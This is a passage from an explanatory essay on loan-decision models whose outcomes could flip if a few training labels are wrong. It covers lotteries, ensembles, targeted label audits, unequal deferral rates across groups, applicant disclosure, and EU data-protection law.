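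The favourable-outcome rule can approve more loans than a lender has money for. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the lender can fund 500. With 1% of the labels in doubt, 387 cases are unstable, as in the mortgage data. If 350 of the others are secure approvals and 263 are secure refusals, the rule approves 737 people, 237 more than the lender can fund. Meyer and colleagues also conclude that the rule is probably infeasible when a model allocates a finite resource.

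Even a lender with enough money would have to accept more defaults. In the earlier example, approving someone who defaults costs $10,000 and refusing someone who would have repaid costs $2,000. If 30% of the unstable applicants would default, approving one costs $3,000 on average and refusing one costs $1,400. Approval is cheaper only when the chance of default is below one in six. A default can also hurt the borrower, so approval is not always good for them.

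### Drawing lots

When there aren't enough loans for everyone, the lender could choose at random among the applicants whose decisions are unstable. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one institution isn't necessarily a moral problem, but becomes one when many institutions repeat it and shut out the same people. If ten lenders use the same model and three bad labels cause it to reject an applicant, all ten refuse her. If each lender instead gave her an independent 50% chance, the probability that all ten would refuse her would be about one in a thousand. Meyer and colleagues suspect that random choice would make sense for unstable labels as well.

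Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, add an argument about fairness to individuals that draws on the philosopher John Broome. A person has a claim to a good if others owe it to her for reasons of fairness, such as need or merit. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a lottery ignores the other's claim. Broome holds that someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance, so he proposes a lottery in which people with stronger claims get better odds.

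The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can produce a terrible result. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with the kidney and another has 1%, the second could still win. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places outright to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among those near the cutoff.

They tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people. The aim was to give places in support programmes to those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year, and there were places for a quarter of the people. Allocating half of the places by lottery among people near the cutoff reduced the share of places that went to the intended group by only 0.8%.

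Another version uses a lottery for unstable cases. The researchers trained 11 models on different samples of the data. People ranked in the top quarter by every model got a place, and those ranked there by only some models entered a lottery weighted by how many did so. With random forests, the lottery allocated 32% of the places, and the share of places going to the intended group fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. The drop was small partly because the models predicted long-term unemployment poorly. A lottery would lower this share more where a model distinguishes clearly between people.

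A lender could likewise retrain its model on plausible labels and hold a lottery that weights each applicant by the share of label draws in which the model approves her. Equal odds for every unstable case would be harder to defend, because the applicant in the five-label example kept her approval in 97.2% of draws and has a much stronger claim than someone approved in half of them. The lender would also have to keep each applicant's lottery result when she reapplies, or people could improve their chances by applying more often.

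Random choice among models helps only if the models select different people. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a hospital with too few places in a care programme, using 1,000 patients at a time and four ways of producing similarly accurate models. Two such models gave the same outcome to about 95% of patients, whereas two randomly chosen allocations that were just as useful to the hospital would have agreed on about 75%. Between 10% and 30% of qualified patients, depending on the method, never got a place from any model, so picking a model at random would give them no chance of one.

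Lotteries are also unsuitable for some decisions. Jain and colleagues say it would be unfair to randomize the outcomes of criminal cases, because each defendant is entitled to a judgement on the facts and is not competing with other defendants. They reject the idea that inconsistent human decisions are already random enough, because social biases concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups. The people affected by a lottery often dislike it even when it is fair.

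### Taking a vote

Changing the people in the training sample or the random seed is less likely to change an ensemble's vote than a single model's decision. If 60% of possible models would refuse an applicant, as in the double-bagging example, a large ensemble nearly always refuses her.

When possible models are almost evenly split on a case, a vote among them is still close to a coin toss. If 51% of possible models would refuse an applicant, a vote among 101 of them refuses her only about 58% of the time. Raising that to 98% takes about 10,000 models, and they would still be split about 51 to 49. An ensemble that abstains on close votes, like the one Cooper and colleagues tested, avoids these near-random decisions only by leaving the cases undecided.

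Reconciliation is an alternative to voting. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) treats the disagreement itself as the problem and questions how anyone could justify denying parole based on one model when an equally good one supports granting it. The developer corrects the models using recorded outcomes for the people on whom they disagree. Suppose one model gives a group of past borrowers a 70% chance of repaying, another gives them 40%, and 65% actually repaid. The second model is too pessimistic about this group, so the developer raises its predictions. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes the results as accurate and consistent.

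Neither method corrects the labels. When most of the models have learned the same mistake from the labels, as with the branch that recorded approved self-employed applicants as denied, the vote repeats the mistake and reconciliation moves any model that predicted otherwise towards it.

### Checking the labels that matter

Nagaraj and colleagues conclude that there are only two ways to avoid the unforeseen mistakes that label noise causes, which are to predict for fewer people or to remove the noise. Removing all of it is usually too expensive. But the exact method for linear models lists the labels that could reverse each decision, so a lender can check those first. Meyer and colleagues suggest refining the training data when too many cases are unstable, though they did not test targeted checks. A simple procedure would be:

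1. For each unstable case, list the labels in the smallest set of flips that reverses the decision.
2. Check the label that appears on the most lists against its original file.
3. Correct it if it is wrong, and exclude it from further flips either way.
4. Retrain the model, recalculate the lists and repeat.

In the five-label example, flipping labels 1 and 2 reversed the approval. If both turn out to be right, only the last three labels remain in doubt, and the approval is secure, as shown earlier. If label 1 is wrong, correcting it lowers the score to 0.09. The lender must then confirm labels 2 and 3 before the approval can withstand one more error.

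Correcting labels doesn't make stable decisions unstable. Suppose the lender allows for up to k wrong labels and corrects j of them. A decision that withstood k flips now withstands at least k − j. If k was large enough to begin with, at most k − j errors remain, so they can't change the decision.

The savings can be large when many cases depend on the same few labels. In the earlier example, the refusals of all 20 farmers depended on three old records, two of which were wrongly labeled "denied". Checking those three files would settle all 20 cases and those of later farmers, whereas reviewers would have to assess each new applicant separately. If 40 checks settled 20 of the 77 unstable cases that a lender receives each day, and a check took as long as a review, the time saved on reviews would equal the time spent on checks after two days.

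However, settling the farmers' cases doesn't make the decisions more accurate. Correcting the labels removes the clerical error, but the model still has no information that distinguishes one farmer from another. Only half of the 20 deserve a loan. The retrained model might approve all of them, and would then be wrong about ten people, as it was when it refused them all. A reviewer who is wrong in 25% of cases would make five mistakes.

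Targeted checks are also nearly useless when a decision depends a little on thousands of labels. In the crude model with 5,150 approvals among 10,000 equally weighted labels, reversing the decision takes 151 flips. If up to 200 labels may be wrong, the lender would have to confirm 5,000 of the approvals, leaving 150 unchecked, to rule out a reversal. A random audit would take far fewer checks. If it found no errors in 500 labels, the upper limit given earlier would be about 60 wrong labels in the whole dataset, too few to reverse the decision.

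The two kinds of check need separate records. The error rate among the most influential labels is a poor guide to the rate in the rest of the data, so the lender can't use it to set k. The lender also has to check the labels behind both unstable approvals and unstable refusals. If it looks only for wrong refusals, it will correct the label errors that cause them and leave those that cause wrong approvals.

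Relabelling works best when there is a clear right answer. The legal rules on returning to prison provide one, and Singh and Castillo refined their program until its labels matched those of government researchers. Loan files provide a clear answer only for clerical errors. If the doubt is about an underwriter's judgement or bias, the lender has to gather new evidence or settle the case in one of the other ways.

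## Which groups have more of their cases deferred

A threshold that is the same for everyone can send one group's cases to reviewers far more often than another's. Suppose a crude model looks only at the past labels of the applicant's own group and approves her if most of them are approvals. The lender allows for up to 200 wrong labels. Group A has 5,000 records, and 60% of them are approvals. Reversing the model's decisions for this group would require changing 500 labels, so the model decides all of the group's cases.

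If group B has the same approval rate but only 500 records, 50 flips are enough to reverse the decision, so the lender defers everyone in B. The lender also defers all of B if the group has 5,000 records but only 52% are approvals, because 100 flips then reverse the decision. If both groups are that close to the boundary but the lender doubts only B's labels, it defers B's cases and automates A's.

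The smaller group, B, has more of its cases deferred partly because the test allows all 200 errors to fall on B's 500 records, which would make 40% of them wrong. If errors are equally common in both groups, B has about 18. A lender can therefore limit the errors in each group as well as the total. For a linear model, the ranking method still works if the lender skips a group's labels once that group's limit is reached. But each limit needs its own audit. If an audit of 100 of B's records found no errors, the upper 95% confidence bound would be 3%, or 15 labels, and B's decisions would be secure.

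Rules based on confidence can also go wrong because the model's probabilities are less accurate for one group. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) that some of the apparent uncertainty about under-represented borrowers may be a modelling fault the developer could correct.

### Robustness by sex and race

Meyer and colleagues compared groups in the income data from Georgia, Louisiana, Maryland, Oregon and Wisconsin. When any label could be wrong, predictions for men were more robust than predictions for women in every state except Wisconsin, sometimes by over 20 percentage points.

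Black people had the higher robustness rate in Georgia and Louisiana, and White people had a much higher one in Oregon. Meyer and colleagues suspect that the Oregon gap is so large because only 1.4% of the records there belong to Black people. This is plausible because 1% of Oregon's labels is about 175, enough to change the labels on most of the roughly 245 records of Black people. In Georgia, 1% is about 407 labels, and more than 9,700 records belong to Black people.

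In the mortgage data, White applicants and men had the higher robustness rates, by varying amounts, whichever labels the researchers allowed to change.

### Whose labels are presumed wrong

Narrowing the set of doubtful labels increases robustness more for some groups than for others. When Meyer and colleagues allowed only Black people's negative labels to change, robustness in the income data rose modestly for Black people and greatly for White people. The other restrictions they tried also helped the group whose labels were fixed more than the group whose labels could change.

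A label usually has the most influence on predictions about people who resemble the person it belongs to. Allowing only Black people's labels to change therefore rules out most of the flips that could reverse a White person's prediction, but leaves many of those that could reverse a Black person's.

This is also why the two descriptions of a pay gap given earlier, "women are underpaid" and "men are overpaid", produce different unstable cases. Suppose a model classifies each person as a high or low earner by a majority vote among the five most similar past employees of the same sex, and one label may be wrong. Three of a woman's neighbours are labelled "low" and two "high", while three of a man's are labelled "high" and two "low". If women are underpaid, one of the woman's neighbours labelled "low" may really be "high", so her prediction is unstable and the man's is secure. If men are overpaid,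 one of the man's neighbours labelled "high" may really be "low", so his prediction is unstable and the woman's is secure.

Which labels a lender treats as doubtful affects whose cases it defers. A lender that suspects past discrimination against Black applicants could treat their denials as doubtful. It would then defer mainly Black applicants whom the model would refuse. They would wait longer but might be approved. If the lender treated White applicants' approvals as doubtful, it would mostly defer White applicants whom the model would approve, and few refused Black applicants would be reconsidered. Meyer and colleagues call their own versions "toy phenomena" because these use only two races and two sexes and simplify how discrimination works.

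### Abstention rates in census and mortgage data

Cooper and colleagues measured how often their ensembles abstained on each group because models trained on different samples disagreed too much (low self-consistency). These are the rates for random forests on Adult, an older census dataset for predicting income, and on 2017 mortgage applications.

| Data and groups | Single bagging | Double bagging | Gap, in points | Ratio |
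|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: men, women | 28.4%, 11.2% | 5.4%, 2.0% | 17.2, then 3.4 | 2.5, then 2.7 |
| New York mortgages: non-White, White | 35.6%, 29.3% | 9.6%, 7.8% | 6.3, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 1.2 |
| New York mortgages: Hispanic, other | 33.9%, 30.3% | 9.5%, 8.1% | 3.6, then 1.4 | 1.1, then 1.2 |
| Texas mortgages: Hispanic, other | 31.9%, 25.7% | 13.2%, 10.7% | 6.2, then 2.5 | 1.2, then 1.2 |

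Cooper and colleagues describe double bagging as abstaining more equally. The gaps between groups do shrink in percentage points, but the ratios hardly change. Far fewer people have their cases deferred under double bagging, but a man in the Adult data is still more than twice as likely as a woman to be one of them. With decision trees instead of forests, even the gap in percentage points can grow, as it did between Hispanic and other applicants in New York, where it rose from 1.2 to 2.3 points.

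Double bagging also brought back most of the difference in accuracy between groups. On Adult, individual forests were wrong 12.2 percentage points more often about men than about women. Among the cases each ensemble decided, the difference was 6.5 points with single bagging and 10.7 with double bagging.

Men probably have the higher abstention rate in Adult because more of them are near the income threshold. Individual decision trees predicted a high income for 12% of women and 32% of men, and the single-bagged ensemble of trees abstained on 18% of women and 38% of men. In newer data from California, the trees predicted a high income for 37% of women and 45% of men, and the abstention rates were almost equal, at 49% and 51%. So a lender can't assume that a group with a high deferral rate in one dataset will also have a high rate in another.

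Cooper and colleagues found that abstention rates rarely differed greatly between groups. They also argue that abstaining more often on one group may be better than giving that group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. Whether it is better depends on what happens to the deferred cases.

### How abstaining can widen accuracy gaps

Abstaining can make a model more accurate on average while helping the group it serves worst the least. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this on five image and text datasets, using models that abstained when their confidence was low.

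One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, including those not yet diagnosed.

Suppose that among 100 such patients the model is confident and right about 20, unsure and right about 25, unsure and wrong about 20, and confident and wrong about 35. Its accuracy is 45%. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, it decides 55 cases and gets 20 of them right, so its accuracy falls to 36%. In another group of 100, the same four counts might be 70, 15, 10 and 5, and abstaining would raise accuracy from 85% to 93%.

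Jones and colleagues describe this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. If F(τ) is the share of a group's cases with a margin below τ, and the model abstains when its confidence is below τ, its accuracy on the remaining cases is

(1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

They prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal distribution, raising τ increases this accuracy if the group's accuracy started at 50% or higher, and decreases it otherwise. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognize hair colour, the worst group started below 50% and its accuracy fell as τ rose.

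Abstaining can make a model more accurate on a group and still leave that group further behind the others. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, abstaining on half of all cases raised a model's accuracy from 65% to 75% on its worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next worst, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 points. Jones and colleagues also calculated that the worst group would have done substantially better if the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been spread over the cases without regard to group.

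These experiments used confidence thresholds, but flip radii could produce the same pattern. A wrong decision based on thousands of records that link chest tubes with fluid will have a large flip radius, so it will stay automated.

Gaps in predictions between groups can grow even when abstention rates are equal. In Cooper and colleagues' COMPAS experiment, individual forests predicted reoffending for 48% of non-White and 35% of White people. The single-bagged ensemble abstained on 54% of both groups and predicted reoffending for 46% of the remaining non-White people and 21% of the remaining White people, which widened the gap from 13 to 24 percentage points. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of methods that estimate uncertainty, similarly found that abstaining did not balance predictions between groups, although it reduced errors. Methods that never abstained did best on five of its six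 fairness measures.

### Equal accuracy, unequal waiting

Even if a model is equally accurate for every group on the cases it decides, most of the people who wait for a review may belong to one group. In this invented example, a review takes ten days and reviewers decide 25% of their cases wrongly.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Decided by the model | 7,200 | 1,200 |
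| Model's errors | 360 (5%) | 60 (5%) |
| Sent to a reviewer | 800 (10%) | 800 (40%) |
| Average wait per applicant | 1 day | 4 days |
| Errors in final decisions | 560 (7%) | 260 (13%) |

The automated decisions have the same 5% error rate in both groups, so checking them would not reveal that minority applicants wait four times as long on average and that their final decisions are wrong nearly twice as often.

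The lender could instead defer 16% of each group, which keeps the total number of reviews the same. The model would then decide 480 more minority cases. If it is wrong in 30% of them, it makes 144 errors where reviewers would have made 120. The minority's average wait would fall from 4 days to 1.6, with 24 more errors among 2,000 people. Many applicants might prefer that. But the model's error rate on the minority cases it decides would rise from 5% to about 12%, so a check of those cases alone would make the policy look discriminatory even though it distributes waiting time more fairly.

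This problem occurs in the New York mortgage data. Individual forests approved 71.5% of non-White and 79.4% of White applicants, a gap of 7.9 points. Among the cases that the single-bagged ensemble decided, the gap was 6.5 points. But the ensemble abstained more often on non-White applicants, so about 55% of all non-White applicants would have received immediate approval, compared with 65% of all White applicants, a gap of 10 points.

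### Rules that take groups into account

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues tested group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which trains a model to reduce the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. This brings the groups' accuracies closer together before the model abstains on anything. With these models, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. The developer needs to know each training example's group, though, and the method doesn't equalize how often the model abstains on each group.

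The method in *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) lets the lender choose what share of each group the model will decide. It then minimizes errors on the automated cases while keeping the approval rate among them the same for every group. The model abstains within a band of probabilities whose position and width can differ by group, so the lender might review group A between 40% and 60% and group B between 35% and 50%. The method works on top of a finished model and needs only unlabeled data to set the bands.

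In exchange, the lender must use each applicant's group when deciding, which the law may forbid. Approval rates are equal only among automated cases, and error rates may still differ between groups. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that their method relies on accurate and fair reviewers.

Equalizing deferral rates across groups can also mean reviewing the wrong cases. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how pupils will answer maths questions. With one threshold for everyone, the models abstained on 19–22% of cases for each gender. They abstained on 15–18% in the younger year groups and 22–29% in the older ones, most likely because older pupils get harder questions. Separate thresholds could equalize the rates, but the models would then have to predict more of the hard answers and abstain on more of the easy ones.

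*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) lets a model abstain when a prediction is uncertain or looks unfair, and makes the reasons explainable. This can catch a confident but discriminatory refusal that a confidence threshold would miss. But if reviewers can take only 1,000 cases, each case the model defers as unfair replaces an uncertain one.

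A developer can instead put a ceiling on each group's error rate. Salem and colleagues showed that a ceiling on the overall rate isn't enough, because a single threshold exceeded the permitted error rate in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed after calibration. Their method sets a threshold for each group and falls back on a broader group where necessary. On one set of science questions, it kept two of three language models within the limit in all 500 trials, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

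Salem and colleagues group cases by topic and level of difficulty, but the method would work the same way for groups of people. A group that is harder to predict needs a stricter threshold and has more cases deferred, so the method doesn't equalize waiting. It also works less well for small groups. Even if the model makes no errors on 20 calibration cases, the upper 95% limit on its error rate is 14%, too high for a ceiling of 10%. Salem and colleagues therefore don't set a separate threshold for groups with fewer than 30 calibration cases. Guaranteeing the ceiling for several groups at once takes even more data. With five groups and the same overall confidence, each would need at least 44 calibration cases without an error.

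*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) directly addresses the problem of small groups. When there is little evidence about a subgroup, its Bayesian method relies on the broader groups to which the subgroup belongs. It abstains only when the evidence rules out every fixed prediction as unfair. In the earlier example of a lender with records of only three farmers, such a method might treat a new farmer like other self-employed people. This would keep farmers out of the queue, but serve them badly if they differ from other self-employed people.

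Sargeant and colleagues argue that even a neutral uncertainty threshold can lead to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act, because it can send more applicants from under-represented groups to slower and less consistent manual review. Instead of splitting applicants into two queues, they prefer what they call selective friction, in which a person decides every case and always sees the model's prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. They consider this legally safer but are unsure whether it leads to better decisions. It also gives up the savings from automation, and some groups will still be flagged more often than others.

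## What deferral means for the people affected

In the earlier example, three of the five past applications most similar to the applicant's were refused and two were approved, so flipping a single refusal label would reverse her refusal. What happens to her next depends on how the lender handles unstable cases.

If the lender lets the model decide, the applicant's refusal notice looks like any other, and her application is reviewed again only if she asks. The table compares this with the two kinds of deferral.

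| | Automated decision | Human reviewer | Auxiliary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Seconds | Days or weeks | Seconds, or longer if it needs new data |
| Extra disclosure | None | Often documents or a phone call | None, or data such as bank transactions |
| Chance of a different decision | None unless she appeals | Depends on the reviewer and the new evidence | Low if both models learned from the same labels |
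| Explanation | Factors in one model | The reviewer's reasons | Factors in the second model, and why the first one abstained |
| Appeal | To a person, where the law or the lender allows it | To a second person, if the lender offers it | Same as for an automated decision |

### Waiting, disclosure and reversals

In the earlier example, a lender defers 77 cases a day and its seven reviewers finish 70. After 50 working days, about 370 cases are waiting, and a new case waits a little over five working days. The wait can be much longer if nobody has planned what follows an abstention. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers who study abstention rarely say what should happen next, and that institutions often take no action. A loan applicant whose case is left without action has in effect been refused.

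A reviewer who asks a deferred applicant for bank statements or an explanation of an old default learns things the lender would not otherwise have known. Applicants with stable decisions don't have to share this information. The deferred applicant loses some privacy, possibly because of doubtful entries in the lender's records about other people. The new documents can also count against her.

Deferral leaves many of the people the model would have approved worse off. Suppose a lender defers 1,000 unstable cases, of which the model would have approved 600 and refused 400, and reviewers reverse 15% of each group. Sixty people gain an approval and 90 lose one. Another 510 are still approved, but later than they would have been without deferral. The lender could spare these people the wait by deferring only unstable refusals, but some of its approvals would then depend on wrong labels.

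Most figures on reversals come from appeals, which people have to start themselves. In 2023, the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans for older Americans denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health-policy organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore fully or partly overturned fewer than one in ten of all denials.

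The denials that people appealed were probably less well founded than average, so reviewing every denial would reverse fewer than four-fifths of them. But many other applicants probably did not appeal because appealing takes time and knowledge. Deferral starts a review without applicants having to ask for one, which may be its greatest practical benefit to them.

### What people say they prefer

In 2023, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni proposed deferring unstable cases. They and other researchers later surveyed 357 people in the United States (358 according to one passage of the paper) about equally good models that disagree about a person. The researchers regard sensitivity to small changes as a form of the same problem.

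Participants first read that several models can perform equally well while making different mistakes, and had to pass a comprehension question. Each then got one of eight scenarios:

- access to a preventive health-care plan
- job probation based on monitoring of employees
- detection of tumours in medical images
- selection for a tax audit
- airline seat upgrades
- rebooking passengers from an overfull flight
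- early access to an app with discounts
- removal of fake online reviews

Participants rated the fairness of a model that mostly agreed with human experts. They then learned that a second model agreed with the experts just as often but sometimes contradicted the first, and rated the first model again.

On a seven-point scale, average agreement that the model would make good and fair decisions fell by 0.12 points, while average agreement that it was appropriate to use the model rose by 0.13. Both shifts are small and come from an exploratory analysis. People may not think conflicting models are unfair, but Meyer and colleagues also consider that participants may have lacked the technical knowledge to see the problem, or that the survey may have failed to capture their views.

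Participants had much clearer views on how to settle the conflict. Each chose eight times between two randomly selected methods, some of which added a small cost, such as $5 on an airline ticket. The methods were to let a human expert decide, train a more complex model, give the person the favourable outcome, give the unfavourable one, keep the first model's decision, or choose at random.

People picked the human expert in 79.5% of the pairings that included one, and random choice in 27.9%. They also disliked keeping the first model's decision, though they generally preferred it to a random one. They were fairly comfortable with a more complex model. They preferred a human more strongly when the stakes were high. A small extra cost usually put people off, but it made no clear difference for tumours, the health-care plan or job probation. In those three scenarios, more than 80% of participants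 had suggested a human decision-maker in their own words before they saw the list.

The survey is good evidence that people want a person involved, but not that they would accept one on a lender's terms. None of its scenarios involved a loan, and the human was an expert who cost little. An applicant might choose differently if she knew that the reviewer was wrong in 25% of such cases and had a two-week queue.

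The dislike of random choice is harder to interpret, because people often accept lotteries for scarce goods. Meyer and colleagues suggest that mentioning machine learning may lead people to expect a best answer that a better model could find. As a compromise, they propose that developers use ensembles to reduce the number of conflicts and pass the rest to people. But they warn that an ensemble can hide a conflict, which makes the decision harder to challenge.

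### What an explanation is worth

A refusal notice usually lists the factors that counted most against the applicant. In a linear model, each factor contributes its coefficient multiplied by the applicant's value for that factor. The interval method described earlier gives a range for each coefficient, so a lender can use it to check the reasons as well as the decision. Suppose the lender finds the following for one refused applicant.

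| Reason in the notice | Contribution to her score | Range after k flips |
|---|---|---|
| High debts | −0.50 | −0.65 to −0.35 |
| Short time in current job | −0.20 | −0.38 to +0.02 |

The applicant's debts count against her no matter which k training labels are wrong. Her short time in the job might count slightly in her favour, so the lender should hesitate to present it as a reason. The method's looseness doesn't matter here because the lender checks one coefficient at a time.

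The reason given for a decision can hold even when a few training labels could change the decision. Suppose an applicant is refused because her income nearly offsets her high debts, but not quite. A few labels can reverse the refusal, even though high debts count against her under every plausible version of the labels. "High debts" is then a true statement about the model, but it doesn't explain why she fell just below the approval threshold instead of just above it.

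Advice about what to change is more sensitive to individual labels. Suppose a loan applicant's score is −0.02, approval requires at least 0, and each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.01. The lender notifies her that she needs to earn $2,000 more. If correcting one label would lower her score by 0.05 without changing the effect of income, she would need $7,000 more. If correcting a different label would raise her score by 0.05, she should already have been approved.

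She may also follow the advice and find that the lender has since retrained its model. Singh and Castillo describe this risk for prisoners, who may face different models in consecutive evaluations. If a new model gives less weight to something a prisoner has worked on, such as education, the risk score may not reflect that progress. They also point out that under their lowest-risk policy, each score still comes from a single scoring system that people can read, rather than from a vote among 78 systems.

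A fuller explanation of an unstable refusal would include the past records behind it. The lender could tell the applicant that three of the five most similar applications were refusals and that nobody has checked them. She can't check those records herself because they concern other people, but she can ask the lender to. A reviewer or regulator with access to the files could make more use of the list of records.

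A deferred applicant may also want to know why the system did not decide her case. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) distinguishes two designs. In an attached system, one component produces an answer and a separate rule determines whether that answer is certain enough to use. In a merged system, the model learns during training to choose between the ordinary answers and abstaining. Schuster argues that an attached system's abstention can be explained only by its certainty being below the threshold, while a merged system's abstention can be explained by the features of the case that led to it.

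The rule based on flip radii is attached, because the lender tests a refusal after the model has made it. But for a linear model, the rule can offer more than Schuster's argument allows, because the exact method identifies the labels that would reverse the decision if they were changed. This gives the lender a specific reason it can act on.

A merged system could give a different kind of reason. Schuster describes an experiment in which Thulasidasan and colleagues randomized the labels of all the monkey pictures in a training set. The system learned to abstain on monkeys, and a heat map showed it responding to typical monkey features. If a lender's labels for farmers were equally haphazard, a merged system might learn to abstain on farmers, and the lender could tell a farmer that its records about farmers are unreliable. This approach would not catch consistent errors, such as those of the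 branch that recorded its approved self-employed applicants as denied.

### Should people know that their decision was unstable?

The argument for telling applicants that their case was close is that it gives them a reason to send extra evidence or appeal. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they know nothing about how an algorithm reached them. Singh and Castillo add that the person affected has to produce the first evidence in a discrimination claim under EU law.

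The main danger is that people will take "unstable" to mean "probably wrong". The approval in the five-label example survived 97.2% of random draws, so that applicant would worry for little reason if she were told only that a few wrong labels could have changed it. Conversely, an applicant who gets no warning may believe that her refusal must be correct, even though the test rules out only label errors as the cause.

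Careful wording could avoid some of this. A lender might write: "Our system's answer depended on a few past records that we have not checked. A loan officer will decide instead, and you can send further documents until Friday." This tells the applicant what happened and what she can do, without suggesting that she was nearly approved.

Nobody in the survey learned that their own decision depended on the choice of model. Meyer and colleagues expect that such people would rate the system as less fair, and recommend testing this. Even if people did rate it lower, that would not be a good reason to withhold the information, since the lower rating might be accurate. The researchers favour more openness in general, and suggest that developers publish the share of cases on which equally good models disagree.

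Disclosure matters most when the lender finds that a refusal is unstable but issues it automatically anyway, for example because the review queue is full. Nobody at the lender will then look at the case unless the applicant asks. If the lender doesn't tell her the refusal is unstable, it saves money on reviews, but she is worse off because she doesn't know she has a reason to ask for one.

The lender also has to decide what to do with the model's original answer after a case goes to a person. Singh and Castillo cite press reports from Catalonia that prosecutors quoted prisoners' high RisCanvi scores when opposing their release, even though prison staff had lowered the ratings and given their reasons. A loan applicant could have a similar problem if the model's refusal stays in her file and another department later treats it as a finding.

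### Does she have a complaint?

An applicant can reasonably object to a refusal if an equally defensible dataset would have led to an approval. Meyer and colleagues summarize an argument by the computer scientists Black, Raghavan and Barocas that a bank finds it harder to justify a refusal when another, equally accurate model would have approved the loan. The bank can explain how its model works but not why it had to use that model. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects this kind of arbitrariness with the legal idea of due process.

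But a plausible alternative dataset may be less defensible than the recorded one. If each of the five labels in the opening example has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is about a 22% chance that correcting all the errors would reverse the refusal. That chance is substantial, but the existing records still support refusing her. The chance may be negligible for another applicant whose decision would reverse only if 100 errors all happened to favour them. The worst-case test treats both decisions as unstable, although the first applicant has a much stronger objection.

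Some unstable cases are also unavoidable in any model that learns from labels. Before lenders used models, her application might have gone to a stricter or more lenient loan officer, and few people would have said that every refusal by a strict officer wronged the applicant, so being near the line is weak grounds for complaint. The complaint becomes stronger if many lenders use the same model, as Creel and Hellman argue.

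Her best objection is that the lender failed to find out that her refusal depended on three labels and to check the three files, which would have taken little time. A lender that skips such a quick check before refusing someone a home loan has treated her carelessly, even if the labels turn out to be right. The objection is weaker when the instability comes from thousands of labels with tiny effects, or from a judgement that checking files can't settle.

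### Does deferral answer it?

When a decision is deferred, a person reviews the applicant's own circumstances. The reviewer can respond to what she says and change the decision if she points out a mistake. This answers the complaint that the lender refused her because of unchecked entries about strangers, but only if the reviewer reads the file rather than just confirming the model's answer.

Deferral doesn't remove luck, because the outcome may now depend on which reviewer is on duty. Suppose nine out of ten reviewers would approve the applicant in the five-label example. Random label errors gave her a 2.8% chance of losing her approval, while random assignment to a reviewer gives her a 10% chance of refusal. These are different kinds of luck, but deferral has left her more exposed to chance.

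The same reviewers would be a clear improvement for an applicant whose decision would reverse in half of the draws. A lender that wants to reduce arbitrariness should therefore compare how often label errors change a decision with how often its reviewers disagree about similar cases. If reviewers disagree more, the lender should check the labels, ask several reviewers, or let the model decide.

Bad luck with a reviewer is still easier to contest than bad luck from a clerical error in someone else's file, because a reviewer can state reasons for a second person to judge, while there are no reasons behind the error. That advantage disappears if the reviewer has only an instinct about the case and finds reasons for it afterwards.

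Philosophical work on suspended judgement raises another doubt about which cases the lender should defer. Schuster quotes Richard Feldman and Earl Conee's view that suspending judgement is justified when the evidence on balance supports neither a claim nor its opposite. The flip-radius rule automated the decision for the earlier applicant with 5,100 approvals among 10,000 comparable cases and deferred the decision for the one with five approvals out of five. On Feldman and Conee's view, the first applicant is the more obvious candidate for suspended judgement, because the evidence is almost evenly balanced. The evidence about the second applicant all favours approval, but it comes from only five cases.

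So the rule responds to the amount of evidence as well as to how strongly it favours one side. It is reasonable to consider the amount when the records may be wrong, but the lender should not say that the model is undecided. Schuster argues that no attached system suspends judgement when it abstains, because the model has already chosen an answer and the abstention depends on a separate test of whether that answer is certain enough.

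### European law

The laws described below mostly regulate whether a person takes part in a lending decision and what the applicant can learn or challenge afterwards. None of them explicitly requires a lender to test whether changes to its training labels would reverse its decisions, or to defer the cases where they would.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and demand human intervention, which deferring to an auxiliary model doesn't provide.

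The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract. A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having a loan officer make the final decision, because the score may still legally count as the decision if the officer nearly always follows it.

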